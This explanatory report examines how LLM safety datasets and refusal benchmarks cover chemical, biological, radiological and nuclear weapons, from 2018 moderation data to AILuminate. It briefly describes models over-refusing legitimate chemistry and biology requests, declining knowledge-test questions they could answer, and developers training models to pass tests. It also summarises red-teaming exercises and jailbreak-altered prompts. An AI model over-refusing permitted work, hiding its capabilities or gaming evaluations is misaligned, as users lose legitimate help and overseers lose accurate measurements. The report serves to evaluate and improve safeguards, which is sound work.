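# How LLM safety benchmarks and moderation datasets cover weapons of mass destruction

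## What the weapons categories are and what it means for a dataset to cover them

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to answer questions and follow written instructions. Companies that run LLMs train them to refuse certain requests, and many also use a content filter, a second program that checks messages for forbidden material. Researchers build collections of test material to measure how well these safeguards work. A benchmark is a collection with a fixed way of scoring, and a safety benchmark is one whose scores concern harm. Most safety benchmarks start from a list of hazard categories, such as fraud, self-harm or hate speech, and define what counts under each.

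Only some of these lists include weapons of mass destruction (WMD), a term that covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A dataset with a CBRN category may not cover all four types. A benchmark can have hundreds of questions on chemistry in that category and none on nuclear weapons, and someone who sees only the published score cannot tell.

### The four weapon types

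The category "weapons of mass destruction" comes from disarmament diplomacy. In 1948 a United Nations commission defined it as "atomic explosive weapons, radioactive material weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons" and any future weapons of comparable destructive effect. *New weapons of mass destruction; radiological weapons* (1990), a yearbook chapter from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, repeats this wording. The abbreviation CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) covers the same four types but leaves out future weapons.

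*What is a Chemical Weapon?*, from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), gives a short definition of a chemical weapon as a chemical used to cause intentional death or harm through its toxic properties. The treaty against chemical weapons, which the OPCW oversees, defines them more broadly. It counts every toxic chemical, and every ingredient for making one, as a weapon unless it is intended for a purpose the treaty permits and the quantity fits that purpose. The same substance can therefore be an industrial supply or a weapon, depending on what its owner intends to do with it.

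A biological weapon spreads disease-causing organisms or toxins to harm or kill humans, animals or plants, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*. This treaty's ban also depends on purpose, and applies to agents of types and in quantities that have no protective, medical or other peaceful justification. Toxins, poisonous chemicals produced by living organisms, fall under both treaties, as the OPCW points out. Two dataset builders may therefore file the same question about a toxin under different headings, and so report different numbers of chemical and biological items from identical material.

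Relying on purpose causes a second difficulty, because a line of text seldom shows what its reader intends. One way round this is to judge a text by what it would help someone do. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach, allowing a model to describe such weapons but not to enable, encourage or endorse making them.

The *Treaty for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in Latin America (Tlatelolco Treaty)*, reproduced by the International Atomic Energy Agency, defines a nuclear weapon in Article 5 as a device that can release nuclear energy in an uncontrolled manner and has characteristics suited to war. A missile or aircraft that carries the device does not count as part of the weapon if the two can be separated.

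A radiological weapon disperses radioactive substances to injure people, independently of any nuclear explosion. This definition comes from UNODA's *Radiological weapons* (1982), an earlier yearbook chapter, because there was no ban treaty to take one from. In its December 2023 resolution *Radiological weapons* (2023), the UN General Assembly was still urging states to begin negotiating such a treaty. The resolution described radiological weapons as "distinct and separate" from the other three types but did not define them.

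People easily confuse nuclear and radiological weapons because both involve radioactivity, but the two cause harm differently. For use in AI testing, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) defines a nuclear weapon as one that releases destructive energy through fission or fusion (the splitting or joining of atomic nuclei), producing blast and heat as well as radiation, and a radiological weapon as one that harms only through radiation or contamination. The two draw on different knowledge, so a model's answers about one are weak evidence of how it would answer about the other. A joint heading such as "nuclear and radiological" doesn't show which of them the test items cover.

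Some lists use CBRNE, which adds explosives, usually qualified as "high-yield". The reason is partly legal. American criminal law, in the U.S. Code (2020), counts "any destructive device" as a weapon of mass destruction alongside chemical, biological and radiation weapons, and that phrase includes ordinary bombs and grenades. Other parts of the U.S. government use other definitions. Carus (2012), in *Defining "Weapons of Mass Destruction"*, found more than 40 definitions with some official or semi-official standing, most of them variants of five. Franklin, in *The Interagency's "WMD" Terminology Problem*, complains that American agencies treat WMD, CBRN and CBRNE as synonyms even though the differences affect policy.

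Two categories with nearly the same name can differ in which weapons they include and how much harm must be at stake. The benchmark that Ghosh and colleagues describe, from the engineering consortium MLCommons, includes high-yield explosives in its category of indiscriminate weapons. Questions about explosives are probably easier to think of than questions about radiological weapons, so a CBRNE category could have many questions, most of them about explosives. Gupta and colleagues cover only weapons capable of mass casualties, which they set at 100 or more, whereas the American statute sets no minimum for a destructive device.

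### Three kinds of test

Nearly all the material discussed here comes from moderation datasets, refusal benchmarks and knowledge tests. These can contain similar-looking items, but they measure different things. As a harmless example, suppose a library runs a chatbot that must never reveal the ending of *The Miller's Second Will*, an invented detective novel.

A **moderation dataset** is a set of texts, each labelled as acceptable or harmful. Developers use it to train or test a content filter, also called a guard model. The texts may be posts from a website, messages to a chatbot or a chatbot's replies. For the library, one item would be the sentence "It was the miller's sister who forged the will", with the label "spoiler". In a test, the filter judges each text without seeing its label, and the score measures how often its judgement matches the label.

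Most evaluations report both recall and precision to measure how well a filter's flags match the human labels. Recall is the share of harmful texts that the filter flags, and precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful. If a dataset holds 100 spoilers and the filter flags 90 texts, 80 of them correctly, recall is 80/100, or 80%, and precision is 80/90, or about 89%. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives about 84%. A high F1 score means that the filter's flags closely match the human labels on texts like these. It does not measure whether the labellers were right or what the chatbot would say if someone asked it for the ending.

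A **refusal benchmark** is a set of harmful requests used to test whether a model answers safely. An item for the library would be "I'll never have time to read *The Miller's Second Will*, so just tell me who forged it." The tester sends the request to the model, and a judge, either a person or another model, decides whether the reply breaks the rules. Only the reply is scored, so a rude or suspicious request doesn't count against the model if the answer is safe. The basic score is the share of requests that the model answers unsafely, so a high score is bad. Some benchmarks instead publish the share of safe answers or turn the result into a grade, so comparing any two of them requires knowing which way each scale runs.

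A model can get a low unsafe rate by recognising harmful requests and declining them, but there are other possible causes. It may have tried to help and produced nothing useful, which counts as safe if the judge's instructions penalise only useful content and not the attempt. It may also over-refuse, which means refusing legitimate requests because they resemble harmful ones. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a benchmark made up only of harmful requests, so a tester also needs harmless requests to distinguish appropriate caution from over-refusal. Over-refusal is an acute problem in chemistry and biology because much ordinary laboratory and medical work involves the substances and organisms that the treaties restrict.

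A **knowledge test** measures what a model knows or can work out, not what it is willing to do. Its questions have correct answers and are usually multiple-choice. One for the library might be "Which character in *The Miller's Second Will* once worked as a notary's clerk: the miller, his sister, the doctor or the vicar?" The score is the percentage correct, so with four options a model that knows nothing will still get about 25% by guessing. If a model knows a fraction *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. A score of 62.5% therefore corresponds to knowing half the answers.

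Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue that a model that scores low on *The WMDP Benchmark*, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, probably lacks the knowledge it would need to help a malicious user. They consider a high score weaker evidence that a model could help, because a model can know many separate facts and still be unable to combine them in the right order. A low score can also mislead, because a model may decline to answer questions it could have got right. Unless the tester checks for this, the test will count those refusals as missing knowledge.

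The question about the notary's clerk is also a proxy question, which tests knowledge close to the dangerous knowledge, in this case the novel's solution, without giving it away. Real test builders have a stronger reason to use proxies, which is information hazard, the risk that comes from publishing true information. A public test with direct questions and correct answers about making weapons would help anyone who wanted to make them, and Li and colleagues chose proxies for this reason. Using proxies requires an extra assumption, that performance on them tracks performance on the questions that are too dangerous to publish.

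None of the three instruments measures uplift, which is what many people have in mind when they ask whether a model is dangerous. Uplift is how much a model improves a person's ability to do harm compared with the other tools they have. Gupta and colleagues define it as improvement over public tools such as an ordinary search engine. Measuring it requires human participants, some with the model and some without. A model could do very well on a knowledge test and provide little uplift if a search engine would have helped the same person as much.

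### Three degrees of coverage

Because there are four weapon types and three instruments, "this dataset covers WMD" could mean many things. It helps to consider each weapon type separately and distinguish three degrees of coverage. At the lowest, the weapon type appears in the dataset's category list. At the middle degree, it has its own test items. At the highest, it has its own reported score.

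A hypothetical refusal benchmark has a category called "chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons". It contains 200 requests, 150 about chemical weapons and 50 about biological weapons. The builders meant to write requests about radiological and nuclear weapons too, but never found a suitable expert. When they test a model, it answers 15 of the 200 requests unsafely, and they publish an unsafe response rate of 7.5% for the whole category.

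Radiological and nuclear weapons get only the lowest degree of coverage here. The category's name includes them, but there are no requests about either, so the 7.5% doesn't measure how the model would respond to one. A developer could truthfully say that the model had been tested on a benchmark with a CBRN category, and most readers would take this to mean that it had been tested on all four types.

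Biological weapons are better covered, with 50 requests, but they still have no separate score. Suppose 6 of the 15 unsafe answers were to chemical requests and 9 to biological ones, giving rates of 6/150, or 4%, and 9/50, or 18%. Readers can't tell from the published figure that the model is more than four times as likely to fail on biological requests, because chemical requests outnumber them and dominate the average. Outsiders can work out the separate rates if the builders release every request and result marked with its weapon type, but not if they release only the category total.

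The same check works for the other instruments. In a moderation dataset, the middle degree requires texts that are labeled with the weapon type, or at least identifiable as being about it. The highest degree requires recall and precision for those texts alone. If 5 texts in 1,000 concern nuclear weapons and a filter misses all of them, its overall accuracy falls by only half a percentage point. Among knowledge tests, WMDP has "weapons of mass destruction" in its full name, but its three parts cover biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, not radiological or nuclear weapons.

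The three degrees of coverage do not always build on one another. A dataset with a broad category such as "illegal weapons" may contain a handful of nuclear items even though the word "nuclear" appears nowhere in its list of categories. An accurate count therefore requires checking the items as well as the category names, which is possible only when the dataset's builders have published the items. Information hazard is a legitimate reason to withhold them, and when they are withheld, a weapons category missing from the public record may have gone untested or may have been tested without being disclosed.

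Even a separate score can be nearly worthless if it is based on too few items. Suppose a benchmark has five requests on radiological weapons and a model answers all five safely, so its reported unsafe rate is 0%. If the model's true unsafe rate on such requests were *p*, the chance of five safe answers would be (1 − *p*)⁵, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 45%. The result is therefore compatible with a model that answers more than two in five such requests unsafely. With 100 safe answers out of 100, the corresponding limit is about 3%. Both figures assume that the requests are independent and typical of what people would really ask, and near-copies of one request are far from meeting those assumptions.

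## Datasets from 2018 to 2022, and why they held almost no weapons content

Researchers began publishing safety datasets for language models in 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT drew wide attention to the subject. In *SafetyPrompts*, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024) reviewed 144 such datasets published between June 2018 and December 2024. They started with their own list of 44, added 51 that other researchers suggested, and found the last 49 by following references between papers. They included only text datasets that anyone could download and that were relevant to safety. Their definition of safety covered bias, toxic language, malicious instructions and moral values, so it was broad enough that a set of questions about weapons would have qualified.

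Only 42 of the 144 datasets date from before 2023. Nine are from 2020 or earlier, 16 from 2021 and 17 from 2022. Researchers published 43 in 2023 alone.

### What the early datasets measured

Social bias was the main subject of the 25 datasets from 2018 to 2021. Fourteen measure it, and 13 of those cover gender. The two oldest test whether a model uses stereotypes to decide which person a pronoun refers to. For example, in a sentence about an engineer and a client, a biased model is more likely to link "he" than "she" to the engineer.

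Datasets like these can grow very large without covering any new kind of harm. HolisticBias, from 2022, combines 26 sentence templates with about 600 descriptions of people to produce roughly 460,000 test cases, all of which concern how a model treats different groups. Most of the 11 datasets from 2018 to 2021 that do not measure bias deal with moral judgement or with rude and abusive conversation. Social Chemistry 101, one of those 11, is about social norms.

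In 2022 a different type of dataset became prominent, which Röttger and colleagues call "broad safety" because each one covers several kinds of harm. Companies drove the change. Anthropic released two collections of conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful replies, and Meta published a general safety evaluation. If any early datasets contain weapons items, these are the most likely to, since a bias dataset has no category for them.

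Röttger and colleagues did not count weapons categories, so their review can't settle whether early datasets covered weapons. They recorded 23 pieces of information about each dataset, including its language, licence and size. They classified its purpose as broad safety, narrow safety, value alignment, bias or other, and added free-text tags, but they had no field for hazard categories. Their figures show that early researchers were mostly working on other problems, but one has to look at a dataset's labels to find out whether they could include weapons. The 144 datasets in the review also leave out two of the most influential early collections, from Jigsaw and OpenAI.

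### Where a weapons question would have gone

The messages that matter for weapons of mass destruction are requests for help, such as a polite message asking a chatbot to help make a nuclear bomb. Most early labels could only catch angry comments, such as one telling another commenter that his whole town deserves a nuclear bomb.

Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds tools against online abuse, released comments from Wikipedia discussion pages for a public competition that closed in 2018. The data has six labels: toxic, severely toxic, obscene, threat, insult and identity hate. The angry comment would count as toxic and possibly as a threat, while the courteous request fits none of the six. No label covers weapons, so even the angry comment's labels would not show that it was about a nuclear weapon.

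RealToxicityPrompts (Gehman et al., 2020) tests models rather than comments, but it relies on the same idea of harm. The tester gives a model the opening of a sentence from the web and lets the model continue it. Perspective, Jigsaw's automatic rating tool, then scores the continuation for toxicity, which roughly means rudeness likely to drive people out of a discussion. The benchmark scores only offensive language and has no hazard categories, so a model that politely gave out dangerous technical information should score about as well as one that politely gave harmless answers.

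The Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset of 2021 consists of conversations with chatbots, which brought it closer to a setting where someone might ask for help with a weapon. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* as about 5,000 conversations in which crowdworkers, people paid to do small online tasks, tried to get offensive replies out of three chatbots. Its central label marks messages as safe or unsafe. An annotator could have marked a polite request for help with a weapon as unsafe, and the dataset may well contain some messages about weapons. But the label doesn't record why a message was unsafe, so nobody could use it to count the messages about weapons.

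OpenAI's 2022 moderation taxonomy was much more detailed. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) sets out five main categories, some with graded subcategories: sexual content, hateful content, violence, self-harm and harassment. The resulting content filter predicts eight labels, one for each main category and one each for the most severe forms of sexual content, hate and violence. "Violence" here means content that depicts or supports physical violence, which clearly includes the angry comment.

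The polite request doesn't depict violence or express support for it, and the taxonomy allows neutral depictions of violence. An annotator who followed the definitions strictly would have left it unlabelled. A worried annotator might have stretched "violence" to cover it, but it would then have been grouped with threats and fight scenes. The taxonomy had no separate label for any of the four weapon types, although OpenAI later changed its categories.

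### The Anthropic dialogues

The best counterexample is the dataset that Ganguli and colleagues built, one of Anthropic's two collections from 2022. Between November 2021 and June 2022, they had 324 American crowdworkers talk with Anthropic's models and try to "make the AI behave badly", a practice called red teaming. After each message, the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end, the worker rated the attempt from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). The released dataset contains 38,961 attempts.

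The workers saw a short list of example topics but could also choose their own, and about 50 of them produced roughly 80% of the attempts. The dataset therefore largely reflects what a small group of lay people thought of as bad behaviour. Ganguli and colleagues mention that some workers asked for help with making a bomb.

It is harder to estimate how many attempts concerned weapons. Ganguli and colleagues had reviewers read a random sample of 1,000 dialogues and give each one up to two of 20 topic tags. The five most common tags were discrimination, hate speech, violence and incitement, non-violent unethical behaviour, and bullying. "Terrorism & organized crime" was among the less common. "Other" was also common, which they took as a sign that no fixed list would be complete.

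Harandizadeh, Salinas and Morstatter (2024), in *Risk and Response in Large Language Models*, later found human tags on only 742 of the released dialogues, just under 2%. Their own list of tags, which included "weapons", combined the reviewers' tags with the names Anthropic had given to clusters of similar dialogues. Because so few dialogues had tags, they used software to group the whole dataset by similarity of meaning, then matched each group to a tag by hand. They put a group of 321 dialogues about firearms under "weapons" and a group of 838 about explosives under "Terrorism & organized crime".

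Those groups make up about 0.8% and 2.2% of the dataset. Explosives count as weapons of mass destruction only under broader definitions, and ordinary firearms don't count. The software also left 11,365 dialogues ungrouped because they didn't resemble enough others. A few dozen conversations about biological or radiological weapons could be among them, or in a group with a different name, and this method wouldn't reveal them. The dialogues therefore contain weapons content, but the tags don't provide a count for any of the four CBRN types.

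Developers kept using these early datasets for years. Röttger and colleagues looked at the release documents for 29 leading models as of July 2024 and found that 13 reported results on at least one open safety dataset. The five most common datasets all dated from 2020 or 2022. They included RealToxicityPrompts, which tests for offensive language, and the Anthropic dialogues, each reported in three releases.

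The Anthropic dialogues also became part of HELM Safety, a public leaderboard from Stanford. According to AIMS's *Anthropic Red Team*, a catalogue page from a Stanford lab, the leaderboard uses 995 items from the dialogues, and a safety classifier judges each model's response. The page marks the test as saturated, which normally means that scores are too close to the top to distinguish between good models. If weapons dialogues are as rare among the 995 items as in the full dataset, a model could fail most of the weapons items and still score very well.

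### Why weapons were missing

People who build datasets seldom explain what they left out, so the reasons for the gap must partly be inferred. Five explanations are plausible, though some have stronger evidence than others.

The best-documented reason these datasets held almost no weapons content is that the work grew out of moderating online comments. At the time, Markov and colleagues described earlier research as limited to a few categories, such as toxicity, hate speech and abuse, or built for one purpose, as Perspective was for comments. They also noted that public datasets tended to consist of short texts, often from Wikipedia or Twitter. Comment moderators mostly deal with people being unpleasant to each other, and someone who wanted help with a weapon would have had little reason to ask in a Wikipedia discussion.

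Rare kinds of requests were also hard to collect by random sampling. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in only 0.04% of the prompts people sent to OpenAI's models, and hateful threats in 0.017%. A random sample of 10,000 prompts would contain about four of the former and two of the latter. Requests about weapons of mass destruction were probably rarer still, so a dataset drawn at random from real traffic might not contain any.

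Two facts suggest that comment moderation is not the whole explanation. First, more than half of the datasets from 2018 to 2021 measure bias, and Röttger and colleagues trace that work to earlier studies of bias in word embeddings, the numerical representations of words that language software uses. Bias researchers were not moderating comments, yet they also left weapons out. Second, when OpenAI had too few real examples of self-harm or graphic violence, it used its language model GPT-3 to write artificial ones. It could have done the same for rare weapons content if weapons had been one of its categories.

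Researchers in comment moderation and bias both look for harm in the words themselves, such as an insult or a stereotype that hurts someone who reads it. A calm technical answer about a weapon has no offensive wording, and it does harm only if a reader acts on it. This is an interpretation that none of these researchers state, but it explains why the bias datasets, as well as the toxicity ones, held almost no weapons content.

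A related explanation is that the lists of risks followed social media platforms' policies. Some evidence from the time supports this. Ganguli and colleagues wrote that they based their 20 tags on published taxonomies of harm, industry content moderation guidelines, and their own reading of the 100 most harmful conversations. A list that starts from moderation guidelines will probably resemble the categories moderators use.

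But categories based on company policy can include weapons. *HarmBench* (2024), a later refusal benchmark, based its categories on the usage policies of four AI developers and on research about malicious use, and it has a category for chemical and biological weapons. The difference may be whose policies the builders consulted. A social network mainly regulates what its users show one another, while an AI developer also has to regulate what its product helps them do. For the years before 2023 this is an inference, and the terrorism tag in the Anthropic dialogues suggests that lists derived from moderation covered more than insults.

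The third explanation concerns the annotators' expertise. A lay person can recognise an insult but usually can't tell whether a technical answer is correct. Ganguli and colleagues raised this problem. Some of their crowdworkers had made requests whose answers took knowledge of weapons or chemistry to judge, and Anthropic did not know whether the workers had that knowledge. A worker who received a long, confident reply about explosives could see that the model had not refused, but might not be able to tell whether the reply was dangerous or nonsense. Ganguli and colleagues suggested asking specialist organisations to do such testing, or letting workers mark the attempts that needed an expert. Anthropic later turned to specialists, and its *Frontier Threats Red Teaming for AI Safety* describes more than 150 hours of work with biosecurity experts over six months.

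Lack of expertise explains why early datasets couldn't measure how useful a dangerous answer was. It is a much weaker explanation for why they had no weapons items, because almost anyone can see that a message asks for help with a chemical weapon, which is all a basic moderation label requires, and almost anyone can recognise a refusal.

Dataset builders also tolerated considerable disagreement on subjects that needed no expertise. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate the same dialogues as the worker who had attempted the attack, and the four agreed little on how well it had succeeded. Their Fleiss's kappa was 0.32, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It reached 0.55 at best, when Ganguli and colleagues reduced the ratings to success or failure and left out the worker's own. They published the dataset anyway. Markov and colleagues faced similar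 disputes and responded with more precise instructions and regular meetings to discuss hard cases. Researchers expected to manage doubtful labels, so they could presumably have managed them for weapons too.

Perhaps nobody tested for weapons help because the models of the time could give so little of it. The largest chatbot in the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset had 2.7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, and Anthropic's largest had 52 billion. Even Anthropic's models made things up. Ganguli and colleagues found that some home addresses their models gave out did not exist, and in one published dialogue a model offers invented information before it refuses. Many of the earliest tests had a model fill in a missing word or finish a sentence, which suited the models of 2018 to 2020 but left no way to ask for help.

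This explanation is mostly hindsight. The closest contemporary statement is a warning from Ganguli and colleagues that red teaming might turn up worse harms as systems became more capable, but they did not offer it as a reason for leaving anything out. The timing does fit the explanation, since OpenAI brought in outside experts to test GPT-4 before its release in 2023.

A content filter, however, has a reason to flag a request for a weapon even if the model would answer with nonsense, because the request is evidence about the user. People also tried to get harmful answers from the models despite the models' weakness. Ganguli and colleagues found that attempts to get advice on committing violence seemed to succeed more often than attempts to get offensive language. But the workers rated their own success, so this shows that the models were willing to answer, not whether the advice was any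 good.

Of the possible explanations, the idea that researchers thought weapons items too dangerous to publish has the least support from this period. Ganguli and colleagues listed the risks of releasing their data, and the list doesn't mention information about weapons. Someone could use the dialogues to train a deliberately harmful model or to find weaknesses in systems already in use. Readers might come across offensive text, personal information might have slipped through, and critics might pick out the worst examples to embarrass the company. They used an automatic filter to remove dialogues that seemed to contain personal details. After consulting academic experts and representatives of three other companies, they released the rest, including conversations about explosives.

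Developers began to state concerns about publication explicitly when they started testing with specialists. Anthropic warned that the knowledge behind its biosecurity evaluations is likely to be sensitive, and that the work therefore requires trusted partners and strong information security. That caution does not explain the datasets of 2018, when the typical new dataset was about pronouns. Fear of publication is also a poor reason to leave requests about weapons out of a refusal benchmark, because a request without an answer reveals far less than a question with its correct answer attached.

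The public record can't rule this explanation out, though, because anything kept secret would be missing from it. Ganguli and colleagues observed in 2022 that most organisations that red-team their systems have strong incentives not to share what they find. Private testing was certainly common by 2024. Röttger and colleagues found safety results in 16 model releases, 11 of which used data that the developer had not disclosed.

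## Refusal benchmarks from 2023 to 2026

After ChatGPT's release, researchers began writing large sets of requests to test whether chatbots would help someone do harm. Polite requests for help with a weapon now clearly belonged in a safety test, but they seldom had their own label. Most benchmarks that name particular weapon types date from 2024 or later.

### From scattered requests to named weapon types

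AdvBench, from 2023, is a list of harmful requests without hazard categories, so a tester who wanted a result for nuclear weapons would have to pick out any relevant requests by hand. Do-Not-Answer and SimpleSafetyTests, from the same year, sort their requests into categories but group weapons with other illegal activity. None of the three has a separate score for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

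The early benchmarks also judged replies crudely. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) describes how testers searched each reply for stock phrases such as "sorry" and counted a match as a refusal. A model that apologised and then answered would therefore be counted as refusing. Later benchmarks mostly have another language model judge the whole reply, which solves this problem but makes every score depend on how good the judge is.

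In 2024 the categories became more specific. HarmBench's category for chemical and biological weapons names two of the four types, but combining them hides any difference between them. AIR-Bench has 314 fine-grained risk categories, but that doesn't guarantee much detail on weapons. Knight and colleagues judged only five of the 20 risks it connects to American law relevant to national security and public safety, and one of those five is simply "weapons". They also object that SORRY-Bench follows laws and policies about AI rather than the wider body of security law. They were introducing a competing benchmark, so they had a reason to stress the gap.

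New benchmarks often extend older ones. HarmBench draws on AdvBench, for example, and AIR-Bench builds on HarmBench. Good results on several of these benchmarks are therefore weaker evidence of safety than they look, because the tests may all miss the same risks.

*ALERT* (Tedeschi, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024) separates the weapon types more than HarmBench does. Its 32 classes of harmful requests include one for chemical weapons, one for biological weapons, and one for nuclear and radioactive weapons. All three definitions cover acquiring and using the weapons as well as making them.

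Tedeschi and colleagues built part of ALERT from the first message of each of Anthropic's 2022 dialogues. They sorted these messages into classes with keyword lists and an automatic classifier, which left about 10,000 requests. To give each class at least 100, they filled in sentence templates and had a language model paraphrase the results, which brought the total to about 15,000. The Anthropic dialogues seem to contain little about weapons of mass destruction, so templates may have produced a good share of the items in the three classes that cover them. Paraphrases of a few templates are not independent tests, so the effective sample is probably smaller than the number of items.

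The size of each class can be inferred from the published scores, because the smaller the class, the more each unsafe answer lowers a model's score. In a class of 200 requests, each one lowers it by half a percentage point. The scores fit 216 chemical, 213 biological, and 161 nuclear and radioactive requests, which together make up about 4% of the 15,000 requests.

Tedeschi and colleagues tested ten models in 2024 and published the percentage of safe answers for every class. GPT-4 and Llama 2 scored 100% in all three of these weapons classes. Each of the other eight models scored lower on chemical weapons than on the other two. Mistral, for instance, answered 77.3% of the chemical requests safely, compared with 85.9% of the biological ones and 95.0% of the nuclear and radioactive ones. Its overall score of 75.5% does not show these differences.

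It is unclear why chemical weapons came out worst. Models may find it harder to distinguish chemical weapons requests from ordinary chemistry questions. They may also know less about nuclear weapons and give vaguer answers, which a judge would be more likely to rate as safe. ALERT records only whether an answer was safe, as judged by Llama Guard, a content filter that makes errors. Tedeschi and colleagues call a model safe in a class if at least 99% of its answers are safe, so a model loses that label for nuclear and radioactive weapons if just two of its 161 answers are unsafe.

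ALERT also has about 30,000 requests altered to get past a model's safeguards. ALERT reports the results for these by method of attack, not by hazard, so they don't show how often a model still refuses when the altered request is about nuclear weapons.

### The MLCommons definition

MLCommons, the consortium behind AILuminate, put more work into defining an unsafe answer. In *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*, Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) set out 13 hazard categories and built tests for seven of them, with 43,090 prompts in all. They called this April 2024 version a proof of concept and warned against using it to judge whether a real system was safe. One of the seven tests covers "indiscriminate weapons", a category whose definition names all four CBRN types and high-yield explosives.

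AILuminate later kept the same rule, under which a response may describe the creation of such weapons but may not "enable, encourage, or endorse" it. A judge who followed this definition would therefore not penalise a model for explaining the history of a nuclear programme or what a treaty bans.

The definition covers only creating a weapon, so it is narrower than the category's name suggests. Vidgen and colleagues put encouragement to use a weapon under violent crimes. They don't mention acquiring, storing or transporting one, although a judge could reasonably decide that help with acquiring materials enables creation. ALERT's definitions explicitly include acquisition and use, so the same reply could count as a weapons failure on ALERT but not on the MLCommons test.

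Vidgen and colleagues also wrote no weapons prompts involving terrorists, because they wanted every prompt to fit exactly one category and terrorism belongs to violent crimes. They acknowledge that much of the real concern about these weapons is terrorist-related. They wanted clear-cut cases, so they left out requests for knowledge that is harmless in itself but could be one step towards causing harm, although such unclear cases are a large part of the problem in chemistry and biology.

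"Describe" and "enable" can also be hard to tell apart, since a sufficiently detailed description is a set of instructions. Ghosh and colleagues address this in the guidance for the next version, AILuminate v1.0, under which a model may give general, widely known information that is too indirect to act on, unless the user shows malicious intent. It may not help with obscure or secret information or assemble publicly available information into a plan of action. The last restriction matters for language models because combining scattered information is one of their strengths.

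Annotators may lack the expertise to tell obscure facts from textbook ones, a problem that had already come up in Anthropic's work with crowdworkers. Under the guidance, annotators should assume benign intent when a case is truly ambiguous and send borderline cases for further review. An annotator who finds a case ambiguous only because they don't understand it could let a dangerous answer pass.

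### How the first MLCommons test worked

The v0.5 weapons test has 2,290 prompts, about 5% of the total. Vidgen and colleagues made them by inserting only 110 hand-written fragments into templates. Each fragment is a short phrase that names an activity or expresses an opinion. The templates are questions about how to do something or whether it is a good idea, statements that the user intends to do it, and requests for the model to agree with an opinion.

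This variety helps test whether a model will endorse a terrible idea, but it also means that many of the prompts don't ask for technical help. A model could do well on these by expressing disapproval, which is weak evidence of how it would respond to a technical question. And a model that handles one fragment badly may fail many of the prompts made from it, so the 2,290 prompts provide much less evidence than 2,290 unrelated requests would.

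Of the 2,290 weapons prompts, 720 represent a typical user with no bad intentions and 1,570 represent a malicious user with little technical knowledge. The published unsafe rate combines both groups, so a model that answered 3% of the malicious prompts unsafely and none of the ordinary ones would have a reported rate of about 2.1%. The ordinary prompts could have been used to test for over-refusal, but Vidgen and colleagues did not have the resources to do this.

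They also kept specialist terms out of the prompts so that they could publish the full set, and admitted that this made the prompts less effective. They kept the models' replies private because some might have helped a malicious reader. The prompts use everyday language, so they test whether a model recognises an obvious reference to a weapon. They don't test how it responds to someone with relevant training, who might ask about a technical step without using any alarming word.

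*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 72 (34%) explicitly documented blind spots of this sort.

Vidgen and colleagues tested 13 models released between March 2023 and February 2024 but did not name them in the results. They graded each model on each hazard mainly by comparing it with a reference model. The reference model gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the weapons prompts, or about seven of 2,290, its lowest rate for any of the seven hazards. A model with at least four times the reference rate received the worst grade, "high risk", so about 28 unsafe answers to the weapons prompts would be enough.

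Differences this small require an accurate judge, and Llama Guard was not very accurate. Human annotators checked 660 replies that it had flagged as unsafe and agreed about only 358 of them. They also checked 660 replies that it had passed and found 88 unsafe. More than 95% of all replies had passed, so if the sample is representative, Llama Guard missed several times as many unsafe replies as it caught. The sample may not be representative, because it deliberately included replies from every hazard and model. Still, a weapons failure rate of 0.3% is hard to trust when Llama Guard may have missed failures at a much higher rate than that.

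A model's overall grade was its worst grade on any of the seven tests, a rule that suits rare but severe hazards. A high-risk grade for weapons therefore made the model high risk overall, however well it did on the other tests. Five of the 13 models received a high-risk overall grade.

### AILuminate and the problem with averages

AILuminate v1.0 covers 12 hazard categories and has two sets of 12,000 prompts, each with 1,000 weapons prompts. Developers can practise on one set, while MLCommons keeps the other secret and uses it for official grades. Ghosh and colleagues report that 10% of the practice set is public and developers can request the rest. Keeping the official set secret makes it harder for a developer to train a model to pass the test without making it safer in general. It also prevents outsiders from counting how many of the official weapons prompts concern each weapon type.

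The prompts represent malicious or vulnerable users, some of whom have a basic understanding of AI safeguards, but not expert attackers. Each test consists of one prompt and one reply. Ghosh and colleagues warn that an expert who adapted to a particular model would get unsafe answers much more often.

The new version also changed the overall grade, which is now based on one unsafe rate for the pooled answers from all 12 categories rather than on the worst category. MLCommons compares this rate with a reference system's and converts the result into a grade from Poor to Excellent. It also publishes a grade for each category.

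Pooling results across categories can hide a high rate of unsafe answers in one category. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 60% of the weapons prompts and 1% of the prompts in each of the other 11 categories. With 1,000 prompts per category, that makes 600 + 110 = 710 unsafe answers out of 12,000, or 5.9%. If the reference system's overall rate is 4%, the model's rate is about 1.48 times as high. The "Good" grade extends to 1.5 times the reference rate, so the model would be graded Good overall despite helping with most weapons requests. The worst-category rule in v0.5 would have prevented that grade.

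The separate weapons grade shows the problem. If the reference system fails on 1% of weapons prompts, this model fails 60 times as often and gets a grade of Poor. But the overall grade is for non-technical users who want a single answer about whether to buy or release a system, and they may never look at the category grades.

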